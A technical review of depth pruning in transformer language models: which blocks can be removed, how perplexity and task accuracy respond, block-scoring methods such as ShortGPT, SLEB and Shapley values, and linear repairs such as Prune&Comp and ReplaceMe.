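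Repetitive or incoherent text does not explain the sharp drops in scores. Shrestha and colleagues measured how often each model repeated four-token sequences and how similar its answers were to one another. Deleting early or late blocks often made the text more repetitive, and at block 2 of Qwen this coincided with a fall in scores. But near the sharpest drops in Qwen and Llama, the text remained largely intact. Conversely, Mistral without block 24 kept writing after a valid answer, but its scores did not fall.

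A sample from Nepal and colleagues shows how a model can write fluently but get the arithmetic wrong. The problem asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The right answer is 5 hours. Without block 23, the base version of Qwen set out numbered steps and correctly calculated a speed of 0.4 pages per minute. It then divided 120 by 0.4 and got 2,400 instead of 300, and incorrectly converted 2,400 minutes into 30 hours. Llama without block 15 also began correctly, but it miscalculated 20/8 as 4.

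### Scoring arithmetic on the first answer token

A model may get a number wrong in a written solution because it set up the problem badly, miscopied a figure or lost track of its own text. Shrestha and colleagues therefore designed a test that needs almost no writing. They used 200 problems with single-digit numbers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and ended each prompt with the word "Answer:". Every answer was a digit from 0 to 9, so the model could produce it in one pass through the blocks. They recorded whether the correct digit was the most probable token, and how much its log-probability differed from its value in the intact model.

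Deleting single blocks near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both measures. These drops occurred at about the same depths as the drops on GSM8K.

This result shows more than garbled writing, because the test scores the model before it has written anything. The model has no earlier mistakes of its own in the prompt, and it does not have to follow a format, carry a result from one line to the next or end its answer. If a deletion harmed only the model's ability to write a long solution, the correct digit would still have the highest probability at the first position of the answer.

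A later test with seven of Qwen's 28 blocks removed compares the two abilities directly. Shrestha and colleagues gave the model the same kind of arithmetic problem and scored either the first token or a freely written answer:

| Qwen-2.5-7B, no recovery training | First token correct | Written answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 blocks | 96% | 80% |
| Seven blocks removed | 37% | 22% |

Even the intact model is somewhat less accurate in its written answers than on the first token. Pruning lowered first-token accuracy (first column) by 59 points, from about 96 per cent, and lowered accuracy on written answers (second column) by about as much. The damage was therefore not limited to writing.

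The test cannot distinguish a failure to calculate from a failure to read the numbers and brackets in the question. Llama's score also has less room to fall, because the intact model answers only about 60 per cent of the problems correctly. Either failure would still be enough to spoil longer solutions. If a problem requires four calculations and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it gets all four right 66 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent per calculation, that falls to 6 per cent.

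Arithmetic may be fragile for the more general reason that its steps depend on one another. Sun and colleagues ran the middle blocks of Llama2-7B side by side on the same input and averaged their outputs. Scores on most tests declined gradually, but GSM8K was an exception. *Transformer Layers as Painters* shows one sample in which such a model sets up every multiplication correctly but gives 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50. That model still had all its blocks, so the error came from losing the order in which they ran.

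### Unbalanced brackets

Code can be checked in a similar way, because a program that fails to run usually produces an error message identifying the fault. Shrestha and colleagues sorted the failures of Qwen and Mistral into unbalanced parentheses, undefined variables and other invalid syntax. When they deleted block 23 of Qwen, which its mathematics also depends on, unbalanced parentheses became much more common. In one sample from a pruned model, a function to count the changes needed to make a list a palindrome has a sensible loop and comparison, but it contains the expression `arr[n - 1 - i)`, where a round bracket closes a square one.

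A model must track which brackets are still open to choose the right closing one. Errors in finished programs are only indirect evidence that it has lost this ability, because a model that writes different code may also need different brackets. Shrestha and colleagues therefore tested the models on 200 Python expressions that each lacked only the final closing bracket. The intact Qwen supplied the right bracket in 85 per cent of cases, and the version without seven blocks did so in 40 per cent. A random choice among the three kinds of bracket would be right about a third of the time. The researchers did not report this test for single deletions, so the evidence on deleting only block 23 still comes from finished programs.

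### How well the stages predict which blocks matter

The stage account fits the damage at the input end well. Every model in these studies that lost its first block did badly, whatever the task. The account is also broadly right that ordinary text prediction can survive the loss of most single middle blocks. It does not predict which middle or late block a task will depend on, and models differ widely in this:

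| Model | Number of blocks | Task | Damaging deletions beyond the first blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | GSM8K, MATH500 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | GSM8K, MATH500 | 15 and 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | GSM8K | 6, 23 and 35 |
| LLaMA-1 7B | 32 | Looking up a stored value | 8 and 10 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 30 | Predicting text | 8 to 11 |

The results for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B come from Nepal and colleagues, and those for Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-1 7B come from Song and colleagues. Song and colleagues also found that looking up a value in the newer Llama-3.1-8B depended only on the earliest blocks.

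SmolLM2-135M is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a model's middle blocks can be deleted with little harm. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that deleting block 11 increased its perplexity by about 63,000 per cent, compared with 2,700 per cent for block 1. Deleting block 17 slightly lowered perplexity. With only 135 million parameters, the model may have little redundancy, though GPT-2 Small is about the same size and Lad and colleagues counted it among their robust models.

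Averaging partly explains the conflict between the finding that the middle blocks are robust to deletion and the finding that some blocks are critical for mathematics. If 1 per cent of the tokens in a text collection were results of calculations, a deletion that made the model get all of them wrong would lower its agreement with the intact model by at most one percentage point. An average over a million tokens of the Pile could easily hide that drop.

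The depth at which a model settles on its answer may be a better guide to its critical blocks than the four stages. In Shi and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, Llama3-8B settled on an answer at a much earlier relative depth than Qwen3-4B. Similarly, the critical blocks for mathematics are near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B but late in Qwen-2.5-7B. The models and tasks differ, so this may be a coincidence. In a related analysis, Nepal and colleagues sorted the token vectors after each block into clusters and found that on mathematical text the clusters changed most around the critical blocks. They call this analysis exploratory because it used a single long prompt for each task.

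The part of a critical block that matters most varies from block to block. At block 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B and block 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing either the attention part or the feed-forward part lowered accuracy, and removing both lowered it further. At block 18 of Llama, removing the feed-forward part caused nearly all the damage. In the last block of Qwen3-8B, Song and colleagues found that removing certain single attention heads cut GSM8K accuracy by about 60 percentage points, while removing most of the others made little difference.

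The choice of test also affects which blocks look dispensable. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia found that a standard measure of similarity between blocks' vectors selected block 7, whose removal increased perplexity by 9.6 per cent. A test that exchanged the positions of two blocks selected block 17, whose removal increased it by only 2.5 per cent. Garcia also found that choosing blocks by how well one could replace another did several times as much damage to Qwen3-8B as choosing them by exchanging positions. In Llama-3.1-8B the two methods did equally well.

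The effects of single deletions also do not add up in a simple way. Shrestha and colleagues use single deletions to identify possible failures, not to predict the result of removing several blocks. *Who Asks, Who Answers* reports that in Qwen3.5-0.8B, the worst single deletion among blocks 12 to 14 left accuracy in looking up a value at 90 per cent, but deleting all three reduced it to 13 per cent. In the larger Qwen3.5-9B, deleting blocks 16 to 18 together left accuracy at 100 per cent.

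## How perplexity rises as more blocks are removed

When researchers remove more and more blocks from a model without retraining it, perplexity rises slowly at first and then steeply. Song, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *SLEB*, measured this for Meta's Llama-2 models. They used C4 web text for perplexity and five multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science for accuracy:

| Share of blocks removed | 7B: perplexity | 7B: accuracy | 70B: perplexity | 70B: accuracy |
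|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 69.0% | 5.7 | 76.6% |
| 10% | 9.3 | 62.2% | 6.3 | 73.1% |
| 20% | 12.3 | 56.8% | 7.3 | 70.8% |
| 30% | 17.4 | 51.9% | 8.6 | 67.4% |
| 40% | 32.1 | 45.9% | 12.2 | 62.4% |
| 50% | 86.0 | 40.7% | 19.7 | 56.5% |

With half its blocks removed, the 7B model scores close to the 35 per cent expected from guessing on these tests. The 70B model is much more accurate with half its blocks removed. It about matches the accuracy of the 7B model with a fifth removed, although its perplexity is considerably higher.

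How steeply perplexity rises also depends on which blocks are removed. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) removed 12 of the 32 blocks of Llama-2-7B in four ways, and perplexity on WikiText-2 ranged from 38 to 305.

### Scoring blocks one at a time

The cheapest methods give every block a score and delete the lowest-scoring blocks all at once. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, use a score called Block Influence. They run passages from books through the intact model and compare the vector that enters each block with the vector that leaves it:

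$$BI_i = 1-\mathbb{E}_{X,t}\left[\frac{x_{i,t}\cdot x_{i+1,t}}{\lVert x_{i,t}\rVert\,\lVert x_{i+1,t}\rVert}\right]$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is the vector for token $t$ as it enters block $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tokens in the passages $X$. A token with a cosine of 0.96 contributes 0.04 to the score. Like the angular distance that Gromov and colleagues use, the score is low when the vector's direction barely changes. But ShortGPT scores each block separately, so the blocks it removes don't have to be adjacent.

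Block Influence measures how much a block changes its own input, but later blocks can magnify a small change. Song, Oh and colleagues tested a similar score on two older Meta models, OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B. Choosing blocks by this score led to much higher perplexity than choosing them by trial removal, which measures the effect on the model's output directly.

In Shortened LLaMA, Kim and colleagues test each block by deleting it on its own and measuring perplexity on ten passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books. They then remove the blocks whose absence raised perplexity least.

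Kim and colleagues also tested a score based on gradients, which needs no trial removals. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, so setting a weight $w$ to zero should change the loss by roughly the size of $w$ times its gradient. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, and a block's score is the sum over its weights. This approximation is reliable only for small changes, but deleting a block sets millions of weights to zero together. Early blocks scored low even though removing them did severe damage, so Kim and colleagues excluded the first four and last two blocks from removal.

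### Two blocks that do the same work

All of these scores describe a block's role in the intact model. Suppose that blocks A and B both add the same information to the residual stream, and that later blocks need only one copy of it. Block C does a small job that no other block does. The perplexities might be as follows:

| Blocks removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A | 10.1 |
| B | 10.2 |
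| C | 11 |
| A and B | 40 |
| A and C | 11.2 |
| B and C | 11.4 |
| A, B and C | 50 |

Removing either block A or block B alone does almost no harm, so a method that scores blocks one at a time removes both, and perplexity quadruples. The best pair to remove is A and C.

SLEB avoids this mistake by scoring the remaining blocks again after every removal. In the example, it removes A and then C, because removing B after A would raise perplexity to 40. Re-scoring takes more computation, since removing 12 of 32 blocks requires 318 trials instead of 32. On OPT-6.7B, a single round of scoring chose blocks 3 to 8 and block 10, which leaves one long gap. With re-scoring, SLEB chose blocks 3, 6, 7, 11, 18, 24 and 30, and perplexity stayed much lower.

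SLEB never restores a removed block, so it can still miss the best combination. Ding and colleagues give a case in which blocks 27 and 10 were individually the two most dispensable. Re-scoring led to the same pair, with a perplexity of 15.45, but removing blocks 10 and 11 gave 15.43. That difference is negligible, though small errors could add up over a dozen removals. *One-for-All Pruning* (2025) cites a finding from EvoPress, an earlier pruning study, that adding up block scores does not reliably predict how well the pruned model will perform.

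Shapley values take combinations into account from the start. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the blocks are the players and the model's performance is the payoff. The value of block $i$ is its average contribution over every order in which the $L$ blocks could be added to an empty model:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{L!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\big]$$

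$S$ is the set of blocks added before $i$, and $u$ is performance, which Ding and colleagues measure as the intact model's perplexity divided by the pruned model's. In the example, the Shapley values are 0.353 for A, 0.366 for B and 0.080 for C. A and B now score highly because each is essential when the other is missing. Removing the two lowest-scoring blocks, C and A, gives the best pair. But a user removing only one block would choose C, which has the lowest Shapley value, although removing A would do less harm.

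Calculating each block's average contribution exactly in a 32-block model would require testing about 4.3 billion combinations of blocks. Ding and colleagues instead draw 8,000 random combinations that keep 30, 27, 24, 21 or 18 blocks, and measure perplexity for each on ten short BookCorpus passages. They train a small neural network on the results to predict performance from the list of blocks kept. They then estimate each block's average contribution from the network's predictions for 80,000 combinations. The procedure takes about half an hour on one graphics processor.

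This measure differs slightly from a Shapley value because it leaves out models with very few blocks, which nobody would use. The small network's predictions explained about 94 per cent of the variation in performance for combinations like those it was trained on, but only 25 per cent when most of the test combinations kept 16 blocks or fewer.

### Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with up to 12 blocks removed

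Ding and colleagues compared the four methods on several 32-block models without retraining them. The perplexities on WikiText-2 were:

| Model and method | 3 removed | 6 removed | 9 removed | 12 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ShortGPT | 16.7 | 36.4 | 82.0 | 158.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, Shortened LLaMA | 16.7 | 36.4 | 82.0 | 304.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, SLEB | 14.2 | 19.5 | 27.5 | 58.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, cooperative game | 14.7 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 38.1 |
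| Llama-3-8B, ShortGPT | 23.9 | 84.6 | 2,549.7 | 15,138.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, Shortened LLaMA | 20.7 | 79.4 | 5,928.3 | 15,138.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, SLEB | 20.4 | 33.6 | 63.8 | 126.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, cooperative game | 18.6 | 25.4 | 45.3 | 304.5 |

The comparison does not include the intact models. In it, the intact Llama-2-7B would probably have had a perplexity of about 12 or 13. Ding and colleagues measured 13.6 for a version that kept all its blocks but had 37.5 per cent of its weights set to zero. Kim and colleagues measured 12.6 for the intact first-generation LLaMA-7B, and their results for SLEB on another model are close to those of Ding and colleagues. Song, Oh and colleagues report only 5.5 for the intact Llama-2-7B, but they gave the model 2,048 tokens at a time and their figures are lower throughout. With seven blocks removed, they measured 9.1, less than half the perplexity Ding and colleagues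 found with six removed.

Some of the identical entries match because ShortGPT and Shortened LLaMA removed the same blocks. This happened on Llama-2-7B at six and nine removals, and on Llama-3-8B, where both ended up removing blocks 18 to 29. With 12 blocks removed from Llama-2-7B, ShortGPT had deleted blocks 19 to 30 and Shortened LLaMA blocks 18 to 29, and this one-block shift nearly doubled perplexity. SLEB and the cooperative-game method spread their removals over more of the model, which probably explains much of their advantage.

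The results for Shortened LLaMA may not come from trial removal, although Ding and colleagues say they do. SLEB's first step is also a trial removal, so on the same sample text both methods should remove the same block first. On Llama-2-7B, however, SLEB removed block 15 first and Shortened LLaMA removed block 28. In the Shortened LLaMA results, the last two blocks are also never removed, which is a rule of Kim and colleagues' gradient-based method. Trial removal did much better in a comparison from *Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models* (Jo, Ko and colleagues, 2026). With eight blocks removed from Llama-3-8B, it matched SLEB's average accuracy of 56.6 per cent on seven tests. On Mistral-7B, though, re-scoring clearly helped, with 62.0 per cent for SLEB against 53.2 for trial removal.

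The cooperative-game method's lead over SLEB is more reliable at nine removals than at 12. Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B with different sample texts and different numbers of random combinations. With nine blocks removed, perplexity stayed between 24.6 and 25.8, always below SLEB's 27.5. With 12 removed, it ranged from 38.1 to 61.9, and the highest figure is worse than SLEB's 58.1. SLEB does slightly better over the first three removals, but a difference of 2 or 3 per cent means little here. The logarithms of these perplexities are spaced at coarse, regular intervals, apparently because the losses were rounded before being converted to perplexity.

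With 12 blocks removed from Llama-3-8B, the cooperative-game method's perplexity of 304.5 on Wikipedia text is inconsistent with its other results. The same pruned model had a lower perplexity than SLEB's on C4 (65.9 against 90.0) and on the Penn Treebank, which includes news text (173.5 against 190.6). Either this model is unusually bad at Wikipedia text or the 304.5 figure is wrong.

### What a given perplexity means for the text

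A model with a perplexity of 12.6 assigns the true next token a probability of about 8 per cent, on a geometric average. That probability falls to 1.7 per cent at a perplexity of 58, 0.3 per cent at 304.5 and less than 0.01 per cent at 15,139. A model with the highest of these perplexities has lost nearly all ability to predict English text and is unlikely to produce readable output.

Perplexities in the tens are harder to interpret, because the same average can result from different kinds of damage. Suppose perplexity rises from 12 to 58. Every true token may have become about five times less likely, in which case the most probable token might often still be sensible. Alternatively, four true tokens in five may be unaffected while the fifth becomes about 2,600 times less likely, in which case the model would go badly wrong every few words.

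Men and colleagues found that summarisation can fail at a perplexity in this range. When they removed nine blocks, chosen by Block Influence, from Llama-2-7B, its score for summarising XSum news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7, but its MMLU accuracy fell only from 45.4 to 44.0 per cent. In a version of the model with compressed weights, removing eight blocks raised perplexity from 8.0 to 22.3, and removing a ninth nearly doubled it, to 40.8.

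Men et al. suspect that errors accumulate as the model generates text. The larger Llama-2-13B kept most of its summarising ability with ten of its 40 blocks removed, scoring 17.6 against 23.5 for the full model.

### The best blocks to remove depend on the task

LaCo, a method that merges neighbouring blocks instead of just deleting some, had the opposite strengths in the same comparison, so neither pruned model was better overall. At the same reduction in size, LaCo's version of Llama-2-7B scored 15.6 on summarisation but only 26.5 per cent on MMLU, close to random guessing.

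Siddiqui, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs*, found a similar trade-off in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B when they changed only the score used to choose blocks. Shapley values based on the language-modelling loss kept that loss lower than cosine similarity did, but MMLU accuracy fell drastically. The Shapley values mostly selected blocks in the first half of the model, while cosine similarity selected blocks in the second half. When they calculated Shapley values from MMLU itself, MMLU accuracy was higher than with cosine similarity. This result is an upper limit on what such a choice could achieve, because they used the test questions to choose the blocks.

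Perplexity may also be a poor guide because a short answer, like the end token, has very little weight in the average. Wee, Park and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-based Depth Pruning of Large Language Models*, therefore choose blocks by the loss on the answer tokens alone, or by the gap between the losses on the right and wrong answers. They do this for several kinds of task to get a small collection of block sets to remove. A separate model of about 110 million parameters then predicts from each prompt which set will do the least harm if removed, and the device loads only the remaining blocks. On common-sense tests, accuracy was more than four percentage points higher than when the same blocks were removed for every prompt.

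To show why the choice of blocks should depend on the task, Wee and colleagues swapped one block in a set that SLEB had removed from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing block 29 instead of block 30 cut accuracy on BoolQ from 62.2 to 38.0 per cent (the intact model scored 82), but slightly improved accuracy on two common-sense tests, PIQA and WinoGrande. They suggest that block 30 may hold more of the knowledge needed for BoolQ. A simpler explanation may be that the swap only reversed the answer that an already damaged model gave to nearly every question. About 62 per cent of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" would score 62 per cent and always answering "no" would score 38.

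Jo and colleagues choose which blocks to remove by measuring how each one affects the model's predicted answer. They apply the unembedding matrix before and after each block and compare the probabilities of the answer options on 1,024 school science questions. One version of their score is the fraction of questions on which a block lowers entropy, which falls as the model becomes more certain. The method removes the blocks with the lowest scores.

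With eight blocks removed from Llama-3-8B, this method averaged 60.9 per cent on the seven tests, compared with 56.6 for SLEB and 76.5 for the intact model. Nearly three-quarters of its lead over SLEB came from BoolQ, where it scored 64.3 per cent and SLEB scored 42.1. Without BoolQ, the method averaged 60.4 per cent and SLEB 59.0. The method did worse than SLEB on three tests, including ARC-Easy, the source of the science questions it used to choose which blocks to remove.

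### What perplexity predicts

Ding and colleagues also tested their pruned models on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and on MMLU. With 12 blocks removed from Llama-2-7B, the results were:

| Method | WikiText-2 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative game | 38.1 | 17.3% | 23.7% |
| SLEB | 58.1 | 15.3% | 25.1% |
| ShortGPT | 158.0 | 11.0% | 33.3% |
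| Shortened LLaMA | 304.5 | 5.1% | 33.7% |

The intact model scored 73.9 per cent on LAMBADA and 41.8 per cent on MMLU. Among the pruned models, those with lower perplexity did better on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word and so is close to what perplexity measures. Their ranking on MMLU is the exact reverse. The two with the lowest perplexities score no better than guessing, while the other two do better, possibly because they kept the blocks up to the middle of the network. Ding and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits Shi and colleagues' finding that Llama models reach an answer shortly after the midpoint.

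MMLU scores can also rise as more blocks are removed. ShortGPT's version of Llama-2-7B scored 25.9 per cent with six blocks removed and 38.1 per cent with nine, even though perplexity more than doubled. A single MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a pruned model still works well.

Large differences in perplexity may hardly affect average accuracy. With 12 blocks removed from Llama-3-8B, perplexity was 127 with SLEB and more than 15,000 with ShortGPT, but average accuracy on eight tests was 37.0 and 35.8 per cent respectively. Both models were already so damaged that their accuracy could not fall much further.

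The mismatch between perplexity and accuracy persists after light retraining. Kim and colleagues removed about 20 per cent of LLaMA-7B's parameters and then trained the model with LoRA. Choosing blocks by trial removal gave a perplexity of 17.7 and an average accuracy of 61.9 per cent. The gradient-based score gave a worse perplexity of 20.2 but a better average accuracy of 63.5 per cent.

Perplexity is therefore useful for comparing how well versions of one model predict the same kind of text, and a value in the thousands is a reliable sign of failure. It cannot show which version will answer the most exam questions correctly or whether a model will end its answer, and a moderate value does not guarantee a usable summary.

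## Repairing the gap without training

The methods described so far choose which blocks to delete and then connect the remaining blocks without changing them. The first block after a gap therefore receives a vector that differs in size and direction from those it received in training. *Ghosted Layers* (Yun, Jo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the error there is exactly the sum of the updates that the deleted blocks would have added. Several recent methods estimate this sum from sample texts and correct for it without retraining the model.

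### Why later blocks count for too much

Most current models normalise a block's input, so the block computes the same update for vectors that point the same way but differ in length. If the residual stream vector is too short, an update of the usual size changes its direction too much.

Suppose the stream has two components. The first favours the token "Paris" and the second favours "Rome". The vector before the gap is (10, 0), and the deleted blocks would have lengthened it to (20, 0). Three later blocks each add 5 to the second component. In the full model the stream ends at (20, 15) and the prediction is "Paris". In the pruned model it ends at (10, 15) and the prediction is "Rome", although the later blocks added exactly what they added before. Doubling the vector at the gap restores (20, 15). (In a real model the later updates would change too.)

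Doubling works here because the deleted blocks changed only the vector's length. If they had turned (10, 0) into (20, 4), doubling would give (20, 0) and miss the 4.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Prune&Comp* that every block of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B increases the magnitude of the stream. The biggest increase, more than 70 per cent, occurs among the early blocks. *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a mismatch in magnitude in every depth-pruned model examined.

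### Prune&Comp: one scaling factor per block

Prune&Comp estimates how much a deleted block would have enlarged the stream. For each of the vector's $C$ components, it adds up the absolute values over many tokens, before and after the block, and takes the ratio. The scaling factor is the average ratio:

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\frac{\sum_t |x^{\text{after}}_{t,k}|}{\sum_t |x^{\text{before}}_{t,k}|}$$

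If the totals for two components rise from 10 to 15 and from 40 to 44, the ratios are 1.5 and 1.1, and $\alpha$ is their mean, 1.3. Scaling by 1.3 gives 13 and 52 instead of 15 and 44, so the overall size is roughly right but the first component is too small and the second too large.

Multiplying the stream by $\alpha$ each time the model runs would take a little time, so Chen and colleagues build the factor into the weights. They multiply the embedding table by $\alpha$, along with the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward parts in every block before the gap. Each of those blocks normalises its enlarged input to the usual size and computes what it did before, and its output matrices then multiply the results by $\alpha$. The stream is therefore $\alpha$ times as large when it reaches the gap.

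The most striking result was for LLaMA-3-8B with five blocks removed according to the gradient-based score from Shortened LLaMA. The repair lowered average perplexity on WikiText-2, C4 and the Penn Treebank from 512.78 to 16.34, compared with 8.54 for the intact model. It raised average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests from 48.4 to 66.5 per cent, compared with 73.4 per cent for the intact model.

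Rescaling may not account for all of this improvement. The model with a perplexity of 512.78 lost all five blocks after a single round of scoring. Prune&Comp rescales and scores the remaining blocks again after each removal, so it can remove different ones. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested repeated scoring and rescaling separately, removing seven blocks by Block Influence. Average perplexity was 58.4 with neither change, 38.4 with repeated scoring alone, 37.4 with rescaling alone and 27.2 with both.

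### ReplaceMe: a linear map

A single factor scales every component of the residual stream equally, so it cannot change the stream's direction. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a full matrix, which can compute each component of the correction from all the components of its input. The matrix multiplies only the output of the feed-forward part of the last block before the gap.

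For each sample token, let $y$ be the stream just before that feed-forward part adds its output $m$, and let $z$ be the stream after the last deleted block in the intact model. Without a repair, the next block receives $y+m$ when it should receive $z$. ReplaceMe looks for a matrix $T$ that makes $y+mT$ as close as possible to $z$. Stacking the tokens as the rows of $Y$, $M$ and $Z$, it minimises the total squared error:

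$$E(T)=\lVert MT-(Z-Y)\rVert^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $T$ is zero:

$$2M^\top\big(MT-(Z-Y)\big)=0$$

Moving the known terms to the right and multiplying by the inverse of $M^\top M$ gives the solution:

$$T=(M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top(Z-Y)$$

Suppose there is one component and two tokens, where $m$ is 1 for the first token and 2 for the second, and the required values of $z-y$ are 3 and 4. Then $T$ is $(1\times3+2\times4)/(1^2+2^2)$, or 2.2. The repaired outputs are 2.2 and 4.4, and the total squared error falls from 8 to 0.8.

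The repaired model is no larger than the pruned one. The last step of a feed-forward part multiplies its neurons' activations $a$ by a matrix $W$, called the down-projection, to give the output $m=aW$. Since $mT=a(WT)$, Shopkhoev and colleagues replace $W$ with $WT$, which has the same shape.

They also tested restricted kinds of map, and a version that matches the direction of the missing update instead of minimising squared error. That version has no exact formula, so they fit the matrix step by step with an optimiser. The results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with eight of its 32 blocks removed were:

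| Repair | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,217 | 58% |
| Rotations and reflections only | 701 | 60% |
| Separate scaling of each component | 89 | 62% |
| Any linear map, least squares | 21 | 62% |
| Any linear map, matched by direction | 16 | 63% |
| Intact model | 3.1 | 70% |

Scaling alone lowers perplexity much more than rotation alone, which supports the view that the gap is largely a problem of size. Accuracy changes far less than perplexity. The least-squares map cuts perplexity about a hundredfold but recovers only a third of the lost accuracy.

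Accuracy also depends on the sample texts used to fit the least-squares map. Using web pages instead of instructions with answers lowered average accuracy from 62 to 56 per cent. With a quarter of their parameters removed, larger Llama models kept more of their accuracy: 88 per cent for the model with 1 billion parameters, 92 per cent for the one with 8 billion and 97 per cent for the one with 70 billion. When more parameters were removed, Shopkhoev and colleagues found that a linear map was not enough and the model needed training.

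Yun and colleagues compared several repairs on LLaMA-3.1-8B with the same seven consecutive blocks removed, using their own implementation of Prune&Comp's rescaling. Without a repair, average perplexity on three text collections was 2,398 and average accuracy was 42.6 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent accuracy for the intact model. Rescaling gave a perplexity of 186 and an accuracy of 47.3 per cent, and ReplaceMe's least-squares map gave 36 and 59.7 per cent. Yun and colleagues' own method, which applies a map to the whole stream and not just to the feed-forward output, gave 28 and 60.0 per cent.

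A linear repair can also make a model worse. When Yun and colleagues let ShortGPT choose the seven blocks, which need not be adjacent, ReplaceMe's least-squares map raised average perplexity from 67 to 325. Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-LLM*, fit a similar correction to the whole stream at each deleted block. When they removed a quarter of the blocks from the deep end, keeping the last one, the correction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity from 1,179 to 51 but raised Vicuna-7B's from 44 to 71. They suggest that some deleted blocks perform computations too complex for a linear correction applied to one token at a time. The deleted attention parts brought in information from earlier tokens, which a map that uses only the current token's vector cannot supply unless the vector already contains it.

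### The best blocks to remove depend on the repair

ReplaceMe chooses a run of consecutive blocks to remove much as Gromov and colleagues do, without considering how well a linear map could replace the run. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this omission hurts by measuring every possible choice of run in four models, with and without ReplaceMe's least-squares repair.

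Su and colleagues mostly removed blocks in neighbouring pairs to keep the number of choices manageable. Google's Gemma-3-4B has 34 blocks, or 17 pairs, and there are 12,376 ways to remove six pairs. They tested every choice of up to six pairs in Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and up to four in Qwen3-14B. In total they evaluated about 53,000 choices, including those from a smaller experiment with single blocks. They selected the choice with the lowest loss on 16 short WikiText-2 passages and reported perplexity on 16 others.

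When four or more pairs were removed without a repair, the best choice was always two or three separate runs. Removing the best single run instead gave a perplexity 18 to 588 per cent higher. This is evidence against removing one long run just to avoid several gaps, at least when the goal is low perplexity and no repair follows.

This is because deleting two nearby pairs usually raises the loss by more than the sum of the two separate increases, and a single run contains the most nearby pairs. Su and colleagues found that this extra increase shrank with distance and was close to zero for pairs more than about ten blocks apart. They found partial support for only one of the explanations they tested, that nearby blocks compute similar functions.

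With the repair, the best choice became either one run or one run plus a second, usually short one. ReplaceMe fits one map to a whole run, so the map absorbs part of the extra cost of deleting neighbours together. A single run was the best choice in 9 of 18 cases and within 5 per cent of the best in 13. The perplexities for the largest cuts were:

| Model and blocks removed | Best choice without repair | The same choice, repaired | ReplaceMe's choice, repaired | Best choice with repair |
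|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 12 of 28 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 99.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 12 of 34 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 149.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 12 of 32 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 94.0 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, 8 of 40 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 21.3 | 19.1 |

When ReplaceMe chooses which blocks to remove from Gemma, the repaired model's perplexity is 189 per cent above that of the best repaired model, the largest shortfall in the study. For both Gemma and Llama, ReplaceMe's choice gives a higher perplexity after repair than the best choice gives without repair. It is safer to find the best blocks to remove without a repair and then repair the gap, but this still gives a perplexity 5 to 33 per cent above the optimum at these larger cuts.

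Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PCC*, tested a much smaller repair and also found that it helped more after removing a run than after removing scattered blocks. They correct only the 0.5 per cent of the stream's components that change most across a gap, about 20 of the 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. Across four models, this lowered perplexity by an average of 41 per cent when the removed blocks formed a single run, but by only 3.6 per cent when they were scattered.

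### A greedy search and a one-pass score

A large model has too many possible choices of blocks to remove to test them all, so Su and colleagues propose a greedy search. It works like SLEB, except that it fits and applies the linear maps before measuring each candidate. Where the exact optimum was known, the search found it for both Qwen models and came within 0.2 per cent of it for Llama and 3.4 per cent for Gemma.

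The greedy search, which removes blocks one at a time, gave perplexities 20 to 66 per cent lower than ReplaceMe's on the four smaller models when 25 or 37.5 per cent of the blocks were removed. On Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in designing the method, perplexity was 54 to 56 per cent lower. Most of this gain comes from using a search at all, rather than from this particular one. On average over the four smaller models, SLEB's choices followed by the same repair gave a perplexity 19 per cent higher than the greedy search, while ReplaceMe's was 73 per cent higher.

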